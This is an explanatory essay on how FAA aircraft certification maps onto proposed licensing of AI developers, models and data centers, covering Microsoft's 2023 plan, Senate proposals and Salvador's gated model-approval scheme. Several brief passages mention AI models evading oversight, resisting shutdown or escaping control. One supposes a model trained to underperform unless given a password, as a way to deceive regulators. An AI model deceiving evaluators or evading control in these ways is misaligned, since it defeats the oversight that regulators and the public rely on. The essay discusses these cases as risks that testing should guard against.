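# Mapping Aviation's Certificates onto AI Models, Developers, Deployers and Data Centers

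## What does aviation license, and why are the certificates separate?

Aviation certification is the set of legal approvals that a government requires before an aircraft may carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants these approvals separately. The designer needs one for the design, and the manufacturer needs one for the factory. Each finished aircraft also needs its own, as do the airline and each pilot and mechanic.

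People who want governments to license artificial intelligence sometimes look to aviation's certificates as a model. In 2024, Cole Salvador proposed a scheme for AI based on the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. Microsoft's 2023 proposal, like aviation law, would require licenses at more than one stage, for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Judging any such borrowing requires knowing what each aviation certificate covers and who does what in AI.

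### The certificates

Congress has authorised the FAA to issue nine kinds of certificate, all listed in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*. Five of them cover most of what is required to put an airliner into service.

A type certificate is the approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design, including its operating limits. The holder is normally the company that designed the product. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must issue the certificate when it finds that the product is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the agency's minimum standards. The FAA investigates each application and can run tests itself or require the applicant to run them. A company that wants to make a major change to a certified design, often somebody else's, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and leaves the original approval unchanged.

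Approval of a design doesn't cover the factory that builds it, so the manufacturer needs a separate production certificate. The FAA issues one when it finds that the copies will conform to the approved design. This approval also covers the manufacturer's quality system, under the definitions in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The same rules let one company build aircraft from another's type certificate under a licensing agreement, so the designer and manufacturer can be different firms, though for large airliners they are usually the same.

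An airworthiness certificate belongs to one aircraft. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA must find both that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and that it is in condition for safe operation. An old jet with every part in its proper place can still fail the second test because a wing spar has corroded.

The airline itself holds an air carrier certificate. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that the company is properly equipped and able to operate safely. The U.S. Code requires the certificate to specify the places and airways the company may serve, and a companion document, the operations specifications, contains the detailed conditions. An airman certificate belongs to an individual, who may be a pilot, a mechanic or a dispatcher (who plans and follows flights from the ground). The FAA issues one when it finds the person qualified for a position and physically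 able to do it, and it can require periodic examinations and medical tests.

Airports and repair stations have certificates too. An airport needs an operating certificate if it serves airliners designed for 31 or more passenger seats, and some smaller airports also need one. Repair stations, the independent workshops that overhaul aircraft and parts, must run a quality control system to keep their certificates (National Research Council, *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft*, 1998).

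The FAA may reinspect an aircraft or a manufacturer, or re-examine a pilot, at any time. Under the U.S. Code, it may then amend, suspend or revoke any part of any of these certificates if safety and the public interest require it. The holder normally hears the reasons first and has a chance to answer. The holder can also appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. An appeal puts the FAA's order on hold while the Board decides, and the Board has 60 days to do so. In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately, and the holder has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether the emergency is real. The Board must answer that request within five days.

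### One airliner, from drawing board to scheduled flight

The Boeing 737 MAX 7 is a convenient example because its approvals are recent. It is the smallest member of a family of jets already in service, but a new variant also needs design approval. The certification programme began in 2018 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, 2026), and the FAA gave its approval on 3 August 2026 (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight after years of delays*, 2026).

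The design comes first. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) has seven phases between a manufacturer's first briefing and the final type and production certificates, and flight testing is the most demanding of them. For the MAX 7, Corry (2026), in *EIGHT years later*, counts 441 test flights and 686 hours of testing. (Test aircraft fly on experimental certificates, which do not allow paying passengers.)

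Here the FAA is looking for design flaws, which are the most serious to miss because every aircraft built to the design will reproduce them. Two crashes of a sister model, the 737 MAX 8, killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019 after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Building those aircraft more faithfully to the drawings would not have removed the flaw. In December 2020 Congress amended the U.S. Code to require applicants for an airliner's type certificate to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.

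FAA staff next audit the factory's procedures, control of materials and inspections before issuing the manufacturer a production certificate. They look for ways a company could build a good design badly, such as leaving out a bolt, using the wrong alloy or signing for an inspection without doing it. Boeing was already building other 737s, so adding the MAX 7 meant extending an existing operation to one more model.

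Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Corry reports that about 30 finished MAX 7s were awaiting delivery when the FAA approved the design. Before that approval, no airline could have flown passengers in them, because an aircraft cannot conform to a type certificate that does not yet cover it. Once the design is approved, checking each aircraft catches defects that a good factory misses and, later in the aircraft's life, wear and damage.

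Southwest Airlines is the first customer for the 737 MAX 7, according to *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 after years of delays* (Slotnick, 2026), and Corry puts its firm orders at 256. Southwest has long held an air carrier certificate, but an airline must get a new model added to its operations specifications before it can schedule flights with it. This step is meant to prevent a careless company from taking a sound aircraft and postponing its inspections or skimping on crew training. According to the National Research Council, an operator remains fully responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft even when it leases them or pays someone else to maintain them.

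Aviation also certifies individual people. The pilots on a scheduled flight hold airline transport pilot certificates, the mechanic who signed for the last repair holds a mechanic certificate, and the dispatcher who planned the route and fuel holds a dispatcher certificate. An airline could meet every other requirement and still roster a captain whose heart condition makes him unfit to fly. Only the airman certificate, which requires examinations and medical tests, applies to him directly.

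### Why the approvals are separate

The sections of the U.S. Code that create these certificates set out tests and powers but give no reason for keeping the certificates separate. The reasons are fairly easy to infer from how the rules operate.

The certificates are separate because different parties control different things. According to the National Research Council, the manufacturer is responsible for an aircraft's original airworthiness and the operator is primarily responsible for maintaining it. An airliner may fly for thirty years and pass through several owners. Boeing cannot make an airline replace a worn tyre, and the airline cannot redesign the wing, so no one could sensibly hold a single licence for the aircraft and everything that happens to it. The FAA's organisation reflects this division. In 1998 its Aircraft Certification Service dealt with designs, factories and individual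 aircraft, while its Flight Standards Service dealt with airlines, pilots and maintenance.

The certificates also rest on different evidence. Engineers analyse a design and test pilots fly a few examples hard to learn whether it is sound. Auditors check a factory's records and watch its inspections to learn whether it is reliable. Neither process covers a captain's eyesight, which a doctor has to test at intervals because it changes. A design approval can stand for decades on evidence gathered once, but a finding that an aircraft is in good condition quickly goes out of date.

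Separate certificates also let the FAA choose how much to stop. If it suspends a pilot's certificate, the airline can use another pilot. If it suspends one aircraft's airworthiness certificate, only that aircraft is grounded, and others of the same model keep flying. Suspending an air carrier certificate halts one company while its competitors keep flying the same model from the same airports. A design fault affects every operator of the model, and the FAA usually responds with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft that shares the defect.

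The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* follows the same divisions. It makes it unlawful to operate a civil aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, to serve as an airman without an airman certificate, to employ an airman who lacks one, or to run an airline without an air carrier certificate. It does not separately ban flying an aircraft that lacks a type certificate, and hardly needs to, because the ordinary airworthiness certificate already depends on conformity to an approved type. So of the five certificates, the type, production and airworthiness certificates are linked because each refers back to the design, while the airline and the pilot must each qualify separately.

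A drawback of the division is that some hazards fall on both sides of it. A designer who assumes that pilots will recognise a malfunction within a few seconds has made a claim about pilots, and specialists in aircraft structures may not be the right people to check it. Flight Standards staff therefore take part in type certification, to assess whether ordinary crews can operate the new aircraft. Congress also tightened the rules in 2020 on the FAA's delegation of checks to qualified private persons. The FAA may still delegate much of this work, but except for routine tasks, it must review the assumptions about human factors behind a critical feature of an airliner itself before delegating.

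### From 1926 to the break-up of the holding companies

Federal aviation certificates began with the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926. The Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots and issuing airworthiness certificates. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had helped write it, took charge of the new Aeronautics Branch and issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* records that the first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane, and that MacCracken himself received the first pilot's licence on 6 April 1927, after Orville Wright declined it, saying he no longer flew. The first mechanic's licence followed three months later.

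Designs, pilots and mechanics thus had separate papers within a few months of one another. Another FAA profile, *William P MacCracken Jr*, dates Type Certificate No. 1 to 29 March 1927 and reports nine type certificates by the end of June 1927 and 287 by January 1930. From May 1930, the Department of Commerce also required any airline that carried passengers between states to hold a certificate. The U.S. Congress put all five certificates, and a power to suspend each of them, into one statute, the *1938 Civil Aeronautics Act*. The tests in today's Code still follow the Act's wording closely.

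For much of this early period, the companies were less separate than the certificates. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, United Aircraft & Transport owned both Boeing's aircraft factories and Boeing's airline by 1931. The Air Mail Act of 1934 broke up such holding companies, and the airline became independent as United Air Lines. The Act came out of a scandal over airmail contracts, not concern about safety, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes its sponsor, Senator Hugo Black, as looking for ways to punish the airlines. In 1938 Congress barred airlines from taking control of a company in any other phase of aeronautics without the regulator's approval.

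The sequence is relevant to AI because the government was already certifying aircraft, pilots and airlines separately when one corporation could still own both the factory and the fleet. A certificate attaches to a role, so a company that fills two roles can hold two certificates. Separate ownership makes the first of the reasons above more pressing, but the evidence still differs and a narrow suspension is still valuable when a single firm does everything.

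### Who does what in AI

A large AI model starts as a very long list of random numbers. In training, software gives the model a passage of text with the continuation hidden, measures the error in the model's prediction of what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. This repeats an enormous number of times. Later rounds usually reward answers that human reviewers prefer, or solutions to problems that a program can mark automatically. The final numbers are called the weights, and the model consists of these weights and the code to run them.

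The developer is the organisation that trains the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their engineers choose the data and training methods, but they do not write the weights by hand, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in every situation. In this respect, "design" means something looser than it does at Boeing, where an engineer can point to a part on a drawing and explain what it is for.

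Training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centers, and the company that owns or rents out the data center is called the cloud provider. The best known are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute", which can also mean the number of operations a training run performs.

Once training ends, the weights are a set of files that a technician can copy exactly to another machine. Running the model to produce output is called inference. When a user types a question, the model predicts the next fragment of an answer and repeats this until the answer is complete. A popular service runs many copies of the same weights on many servers, so two people who ask the same question a second apart may well reach different copies.

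The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use. Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant to help its staff with claims. It pays a developer for access, writes instructions about its policies, connects the model to its customer records, and decides which actions the assistant may take without asking a person first. The developer trained the model and may never learn what the assistant does with a particular claim. The clerk who types a question is the user. If the insurer wants the model itself to behave differently, it may arrange fine-tuning, a further round of training on its own examples that changes the weights.

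An insurer can also use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The insurer can then run the model on its own computers, with no cloud provider and no continuing link to the developer. If it also fine-tunes the model, it becomes a kind of developer itself.

One company often fills several of these roles. Google trains its Gemini models, designs some of the chips, owns the data centers, sells access to other businesses and uses the models in its own search engine. OpenAI trains models, offers them to the public through ChatGPT and supplies other deployers. These companies are more like United Aircraft & Transport in 1931 than like Boeing and Southwest, which are separate today. Anyone applying aviation's certificates to AI therefore has to match them to roles first and then to companies. The roles and certificates in the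 table below come from American law. The failures in the third column are an interpretation of the legal tests, which do not name them in these terms. The AI column starts empty.

| Aviation role | Certificate | Failure to catch | Candidate AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of an aircraft | Type certificate | A bad design | |
| Company that changes a certified design | Supplemental type certificate | A change that makes a sound design unsafe | |
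| Manufacturer | Production certificate | A factory that departs from the design | |
| Individual aircraft | Airworthiness certificate | A badly built or worn-out unit | |
| Airline | Air carrier certificate | A careless operator | |
| Pilot, mechanic or dispatcher | Airman certificate | An unfit or unqualified person | |
| Airport | Airport operating certificate | Unsafe ground facilities | |
| Repair station | Repair station certificate | Faulty maintenance work | |

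## What did Microsoft and others propose to license in 2023?

*Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023 by Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, set out the company's proposal to require licences for highly capable AI models and data centers. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license powerful AI, and Microsoft endorsed his call. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a framework for legislation that included licensing. The three proposals differ on whether the licence would cover a model, a company, a use or a building.

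### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft based its plan on engineers' description of an AI product as a stack in which each layer depends on the one below. Applications such as ChatGPT are at the top. They send requests to a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which runs in a data center. Different organisations may control these layers, so Microsoft wanted different rules for each.

Microsoft asked for almost no new law on applications. The ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending still applies when a bank uses software to make the decision, and Smith saw no need for a special statute to establish that. But he thought regulators would need more staff who understand AI.

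The exception was AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a city's water supply. The government would define which of these systems were high-risk. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake" that could shut the system down, and operators would have to test the brake regularly. Such systems could run only in licensed data centers, so that someone other than the operator could also intervene.

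The other two layers would need new law, which Microsoft thought a new agency should administer. A developer would need a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model. It would also have to use a licensed data center, whose operator had met security and other technical standards. Microsoft argued that the model licence would be hard to enforce without the data-center licence. For example, OpenAI's staff developed GPT-4 in San Francisco using a Microsoft supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. A regulator who visited only OpenAI's offices would not have seen the supercomputer.

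### The terms of the model licence

Microsoft wanted licensing to cover only a small group of frontier models, trained on internet-scale data and able to do tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. Smith admitted that even after rigorous testing, the company had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to a controlled group of users. He also expected some developers to be careless or malicious, so he did not want to rely on the self-restraint of the leading American companies.

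Under Microsoft's plan, the government would start by using the amount of compute used in training to decide which models needed a licence. Compute is relatively easy to measure and roughly indicates how capable a model will be. It becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with fewer operations. Microsoft therefore wanted to move "in short order" to a threshold based on what a model can do, especially in areas that affect safety and security, but acknowledged that defining those capabilities would take more research. The plan includes no figure for the compute threshold.

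The conditions would require a developer to notify the regulator before a large training run and to assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities. The developer's own experts and outside experts would test the model extensively before release, with other checkpoints along the way. The terms of release would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users and regulators could manage it. After release, monitoring would have to confirm that the safeguards were working and that people still controlled the model.

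The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, had already tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight or resist being shut down, and had concluded that neither was capable enough to do so. No law required those tests, but Microsoft's plan would require similar ones before a developer could get a licence.

The proposed model licence is much less detailed than an aviation certificate. Microsoft listed kinds of tests without saying what result would count as a pass, and it described no procedure for suspending or revoking a licence.

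The plan also leaves unclear whether the licence would attach to a model or a company. It refers to licensing "these models themselves", but also to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which sounds more like permission for a company. In his written Senate testimony that September, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Smith asked Congress to impose licensing on developers. If the licence belongs to a model, the developer has to apply again for the next one, but a company licence could cover several models in succession. Aviation has both kinds of approval and does not treat one as a substitute for the other.

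### Altman's agency and the senators' framework

On 16 May 2023, in reply to a question from Senator John Kennedy, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). "Any effort" could mean a training run, a model or a whole company. Altman based the threshold directly on capabilities, and his agency could also revoke licences, a power that Microsoft's plan left out. Pillsbury, a law firm, named four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

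Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, set out more detail in writing. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, dates their one-page framework to 7 September. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify for a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

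The senators' scheme would mainly license companies. Blumenthal described it that way at a hearing on 12 September, in the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also discussed it as a way of licensing firms. A facial recognition model may be too small and specialised to need Microsoft's model licence, but the senators' scheme would still cover its developer because of what the model is used for. The senators did not propose a licence for data centers.

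At the hearing, Smith praised the framework and extended his own proposal to match it. In May he had proposed leaving most uses of AI to existing law, but he now supported licences for "uses in high-risk scenarios" as well as for advanced models. His written testimony kept the data-center licence.

| Proposal | Model | Company | Use | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Possibly, as an "effort" | Possibly, as an "effort" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
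| Smith, May 2023 | Yes, if highly capable | Unclear whether the developer needs approval as a company | No, but AI controlling critical infrastructure must run in a licensed data center | Yes |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developer registers information about it | Yes | A high-risk use brings the developer into the scheme | No |
| Smith, September 2023 | Yes, if highly capable | Yes, as a developer | Yes, if high-risk | Yes |

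The other two witnesses that day had doubts about this approach. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, said that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing, but that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. If he was right, licensing American data centers would not stop a determined developer from training a model elsewhere. Nvidia sells the chips that fill those data centers, so it had a commercial interest in whether they were licensed. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies tend to reduce to box-checking. He wanted rules on how AI systems are designed and bans on some of them.

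Licensing could also protect the companies that asked for it. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* raised this concern about Microsoft's plan, noting that the company already had nearly 350 people working on AI governance. Smith answered that startups would build applications and that any company could build and operate its own data center. This is reasonable for applications but less convincing for models, because a new developer would still have to pay for the assessments and outside tests. A company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford those too, but a lower licensing threshold would cover firms that can't.

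### The comparisons Microsoft used

The licensing section of the May plan compares licensing data centers to regulating telecommunications network operators and critical infrastructure providers. It does not mention aircraft. It also borrows the banking principle "Know Your Customer", under which banks verify their customers' identities and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Under Microsoft's version, "KY3C", developers would have to know the cloud where their models run, companies would have to know their customers in sensitive cases, and the public should be able to know when content comes from AI.

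Aviation does come up elsewhere in the plan, in four places:

- The airplane appears in a list of inventions that helped build modern civilisation.
- Ground proximity detectors and collision avoidance systems are examples of safety equipment, alongside elevator brakes and circuit breakers.
- Aviation is one of the industries that already practise "system safety", the engineering discipline Microsoft wanted to apply to AI in critical infrastructure.
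- The FAA is an example of an agency that will need AI experts, in its case to evaluate how manufacturers use AI in developing new planes.

None of these passages is about certificates, so matching Microsoft's licences to particular aviation certificates is an interpretation of the plan.

But Smith encouraged that interpretation when he spoke. In *Governing AI*, the recorded talk that launched the plan, he said that AI would require a licence just as an airplane, an automobile or a new food often does. According to the Seattle radio station KUOW, he told the senators in September to "think about it like Boeing", which needs the FAA to certify a new plane before selling it to United Airlines. His written testimony also cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, whose common standards let a plane fly from Brussels to New York without a refit on the way.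 Smith hoped countries would accept one another's AI evaluations in the same way.

At the same hearing, he compared an AI licence to a driving licence. Both comparisons support his point that permission should come first, but they would lead to different laws. A driving licence, like an airman certificate, depends on one person's competence, whereas approval of a new Boeing depends mainly on the design. The Boeing comparison is closer to what Microsoft wanted for models, but it has no obvious counterpart for the data center, which under the plan is a place to secure models and to intervene if something goes wrong.

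Microsoft's May plan would not license individuals, including the engineer in charge of a training run or the person overseeing an AI system that runs a power grid. In the launch talk, Smith hoped for a new profession dedicated to responsible AI and pointed to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which had more than 30,000 members. He did not suggest that members of the new profession should have to pass an examination. Most companies that deploy a licensed model would not need a licence either, so the plan has no equivalent of an air carrier certificate for an ordinary deployer such as an insurer.

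### What became of the idea

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass the framework. In 2024 another group of senators proposed federal oversight of frontier AI hardware, development and deployment, as Senator Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Their safeguards would have applied only to the largest and most advanced models.

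In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put any model trained with more than 10^26 operations through a federal evaluation programme. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would be fined $1,000,000 a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill is closer to Microsoft's model licence than the senators' 2023 framework was, because it applies to individual models above a compute threshold.

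In 2026, policymakers in Washington asked less of developers. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers of the largest models to disclose information about how they train them (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review.

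Microsoft, meanwhile, developed internal rules, which it first published in February 2025 and revised a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Staff check the most advanced models for signs of five dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and the ability to escape human control. They repeat the check at several stages of training and again before deployment. If a model shows frontier capabilities, they assess it more deeply, sometimes with outside experts, and rate each risk from low to critical. Microsoft will deploy a model rated high or critical only after further safeguards bring the risk down, and it says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

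These rules include much of the model licence proposed in 2023, such as risk assessments, outside testing, repeated checkpoints and monitoring after release. They also include capability thresholds, which Microsoft once wanted a regulator to set. The framework takes account of AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, but Microsoft sets the thresholds and decides for itself whether to deploy. This does not prove that Microsoft has abandoned licensing, since a company would not normally ask for a new law in an internal policy. But it puts Microsoft in charge of a decision that Smith said in 2023 should not be left to companies alone.

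## Can a model be approved the way an aircraft design is?

Microsoft's 2023 plan did not specify which test results would count as a pass. In aviation, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on this in writing before the official test flights begin, as part of type certification. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts this procedure to AI models and sets out what a developer would have to submit at each stage.

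### How the FAA approves a design

The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate. The FAA then assigns a project manager, makes an initial risk assessment and works out how many staff it needs. A certification board meets to define the scope of the project.

Next the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of requirements that this design must meet. Most of an airliner's requirements come from published federal standards, and many contain numbers. For example, once a twin-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway after takeoff, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent with one engine failed. That means gaining at least 12 feet of height for every 1,000 feet it travels forward. Another rule requires each emergency lighting unit to have enough energy for at least 10 minutes of light after an emergency landing.

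Regulators wrote these standards with earlier aircraft in mind, so a new design may have features that no rule covers. The FAA then writes special conditions for them. The Airbus A380 had 32, including one for the stairways between its decks. The FAA can also grant exemptions, or accept an alternative that it finds equally safe. Exemptions can be risky. Salvador points out that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement on crew alerts.

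For each requirement, the manufacturer writes a certification plan explaining how it will show compliance, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA judges whether the method is sound and sets the acceptance criteria. For many common requirements, it has published advisory circulars describing methods it accepts. The manufacturer and the FAA therefore mostly argue about what counts as good evidence before anyone has seen the evidence, which makes it harder for either side to change the criteria later.

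During testing, FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings, because results from an aircraft that differed from the design would prove little. The manufacturer carries out ground and flight tests and submits its engineering data, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft themselves to verify the company's figures. The FAA says that the manufacturer "shows" compliance and the agency "finds" it. The manufacturer then certifies that the design meets the whole certification basis, and the FAA confirms this before issuing the certificate.

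Under the FAA's certification procedures, the certificate includes the type design, the operating limits and a data sheet. The type design consists of the drawings and specifications, along with the materials and manufacturing processes that give the aircraft its strength. It must be complete enough for an inspector to judge later aircraft against it. The data sheet is public and records the certification basis and the main limits, such as maximum speeds and weights.

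### Salvador's gates, and one model going through them

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration, which he places in the Department of Energy as an example. It would divide a model's development into five phases, and the developer would need approval to pass the "gate" at the end of each. The regulator would examine the model itself, not the applications that other companies build on it. Salvador thinks the procedure suits AI because development already follows a similar order. Engineers plan a model, spend months and a great deal of money producing it, test it and release it.

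He also cites aviation's safety record of only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX 8 crashes, which happened abroad. It is also out of date, since a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The MAX crashes, unlike the collision, had a lot to do with how the FAA approves designs.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model called Heron (all its figures here are fictional). At the first gate, the developer reports how much compute it plans to use. Heron needs 3 × 10^26 operations, counting initial training on general data and later fine-tuning. This is above Salvador's threshold of 10^26, so Heron enters the process. The regulator could also bring in a model slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual architecture.

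Salvador took the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and wrote in August 2024 that no model had yet reached it. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. The threshold would probably now cover the main releases of several developers.

Better algorithms also weaken a compute threshold, which is why Microsoft wanted to replace it quickly. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. Salvador calls this one of the scheme's "deep" challenges, meaning that it needs much more work before approval could succeed.

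The second gate comes before training. Heron's developer applies for a training authorization, describing the model's architecture and data, the planned number of operations, the safety and security measures, and where it intends to deploy the model. The regulator also has to approve the data centers. The most unusual part of the application is a set of forecasts of Heron's abilities at various checkpoints, each with a tolerance range. Checkpoints are points during training when engineers save a copy of the model and test it.

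Developers can base these forecasts on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. They predict a model's average error from the compute and data used to train it. Converting that error into a score on a particular task is harder, and Salvador concedes that the method may miss abilities that emerge suddenly. But developers have good reason to forecast honestly. If a forecast is too high, they must pay for security they don't need, and if it is too low, the regulator may pause training.

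Type certification lets a manufacturer such as Boeing build a prototype before it has any approval of the design. Salvador wants AI developers to get approval before training because a model's weights become a hazard as soon as they exist. A foreign government could steal them, or the developer could use the model internally without telling anyone.

Heron's developer forecasts the share of tasks the model will solve on a test of hacking skill. The best existing model scores 40 percent.

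| Training completed | Original forecast | Revised forecast | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5–11% | | 9% |
| One third | 18–28% | | 41% |
| One half | 26–36% | 48–58% | 54% |
| All | 45–57% | 70–82% | 76% |

A third of the way through training, Heron is scoring far above its forecast and is already better than any existing model. Salvador gives almost exactly this example of when the regulator's board might order a pause. He doesn't require the developer to explain the surprise, because it may be unable to, but it must revise its remaining forecasts. The board must then decide whether it would have authorised training if it had seen the revised forecasts at the start. In Heron's case, the board decides that it would have, but only in a more secure data center. Training resumes there three weeks later, and the remaining scores fall within the revised ranges.

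Those scores should only partly reassure the board. The developer can now predict how good Heron will be at hacking, but Heron is still very good at it. The forecasts also cover only the abilities someone thought to test.

Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer draw up the certification basis, which Salvador proposes they do during training to save time. The regulator leads on the requirements and the developer on the plan for meeting them. A standard code would cover risks common to all large models, and special conditions would cover the rest. For example, a special condition might require a model that can browse the web unaided to obey the files in which website owners list pages that automated visitors should avoid. Heron's board adds a condition on hacking, which allows Heron to complete no more than 1 in 1,000 of the regulator's harmful test tasks when experts try to get around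 the safeguards.

The number in this condition is much harder to justify than the similar-looking 1.2 percent climb gradient. An engineer can calculate whether an aircraft climbing at 0.8 percent will clear a hill beyond the runway, but no such calculation can show how much safer the public is at 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 500, because that depends on who is trying to misuse the model and how often. The AI industry also has no agreed technical standards from which a regulator could take such numbers.

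Salvador wants specific, testable requirements that together cover every important risk. But he warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety, and suggests that a new regulator might lean towards broad principles until it has more experience. Starting with principles would let the regulator begin sooner, but it would lose some of the benefit of a certification basis, because a developer can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a principle.

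After training, Heron's developer carries out the agreed experiments. Its testers try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using methods that would be available to users. The regulator, which has full access to the weights, repeats a sample of the experiments and may add private tests. Heron meets the hacking condition as a chatbot but fails it after testers fine-tune it, which the developer had planned to let customers do. Changing the model would mean repeating a large share of the tests, so the developer drops the fine-tuning service instead.

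The regulator then approves deployment by issuing a model deployment card, which lists the conditions under which the developer may deploy Heron. Any other deployment is illegal. The approval does not expire, but the developer must test Heron again as new tools make it more capable, report harmful incidents, admit inspectors and notify the regulator before fine-tuning the model to fix a problem. If the developer breaks the conditions, the regulator can fine it or suspend or revoke the approval.

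All of this assumes that the regulator tests the same model that the public will use, and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. A dishonest AI developer could similarly train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The developer could also win approval for one model and deploy another. Salvador thinks regulators could detect an unauthorised training run fairly easily, but he considers unauthorised deployment another deep challenge.

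Aviation has had its own deceptions. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had defrauded the FAA over the 737 MAX. But an FAA pilot who doubts the manufacturer's figure for a climb gradient can fly the aircraft and measure the gradient.

### What is a model's type design?

A type certificate approves a design, so a regulator applying the idea to AI would have to decide what a model's design is. It could be the training recipe, the final weights, or the weights together with their safeguards.

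The training recipe is the most like a set of aircraft drawings. It specifies the architecture, data and training methods, and engineers write it before the product exists. But two runs of the same recipe that start from different random numbers produce different weights, and nobody can tell from the recipe exactly what either model will be able to do. Heron's developer followed its recipe and still missed its forecast by a wide margin. The recipe can help a regulator decide whether to allow training, which is how Salvador uses it, but approving a release on that evidence alone would be reckless.

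The final weights are easier to pin down. A technician can check that two files are identical, and testers can run exactly what the developer intends to deploy. Salvador's scheme mostly treats the weights as the design. But much of what matters to users is outside the weights. Software that runs a model many times and submits only the best answer can improve performance without changing the weights. Filters that block dangerous requests are also separate from them.

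Aviation's practice is a reason to include such software in the design. The flight-control software behind the MAX 8 crashes was part of the approved aircraft, and it would be unreasonable to certify the wings and engines but leave the software to the airline. If Heron is safe enough for the public only because a filter blocks requests for malware, approving Heron without the filter would mean approving an unsafe model. Salvador partly deals with this by letting the regulator write safeguards into the deployment card as conditions.

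Approving a model's weights and safeguards as one package has drawbacks. Developers can change a filter much faster than they can retrain a model, so the regulator would need a rule for which changes affect the approval. Approving the package would also reveal little about the weights without safeguards, which are what a thief would take. The best solution is probably to approve the package but test the weights both with and without the safeguards. The results without them would show how closely the developer has to guard the weights.

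### Operating limits for open-ended uses

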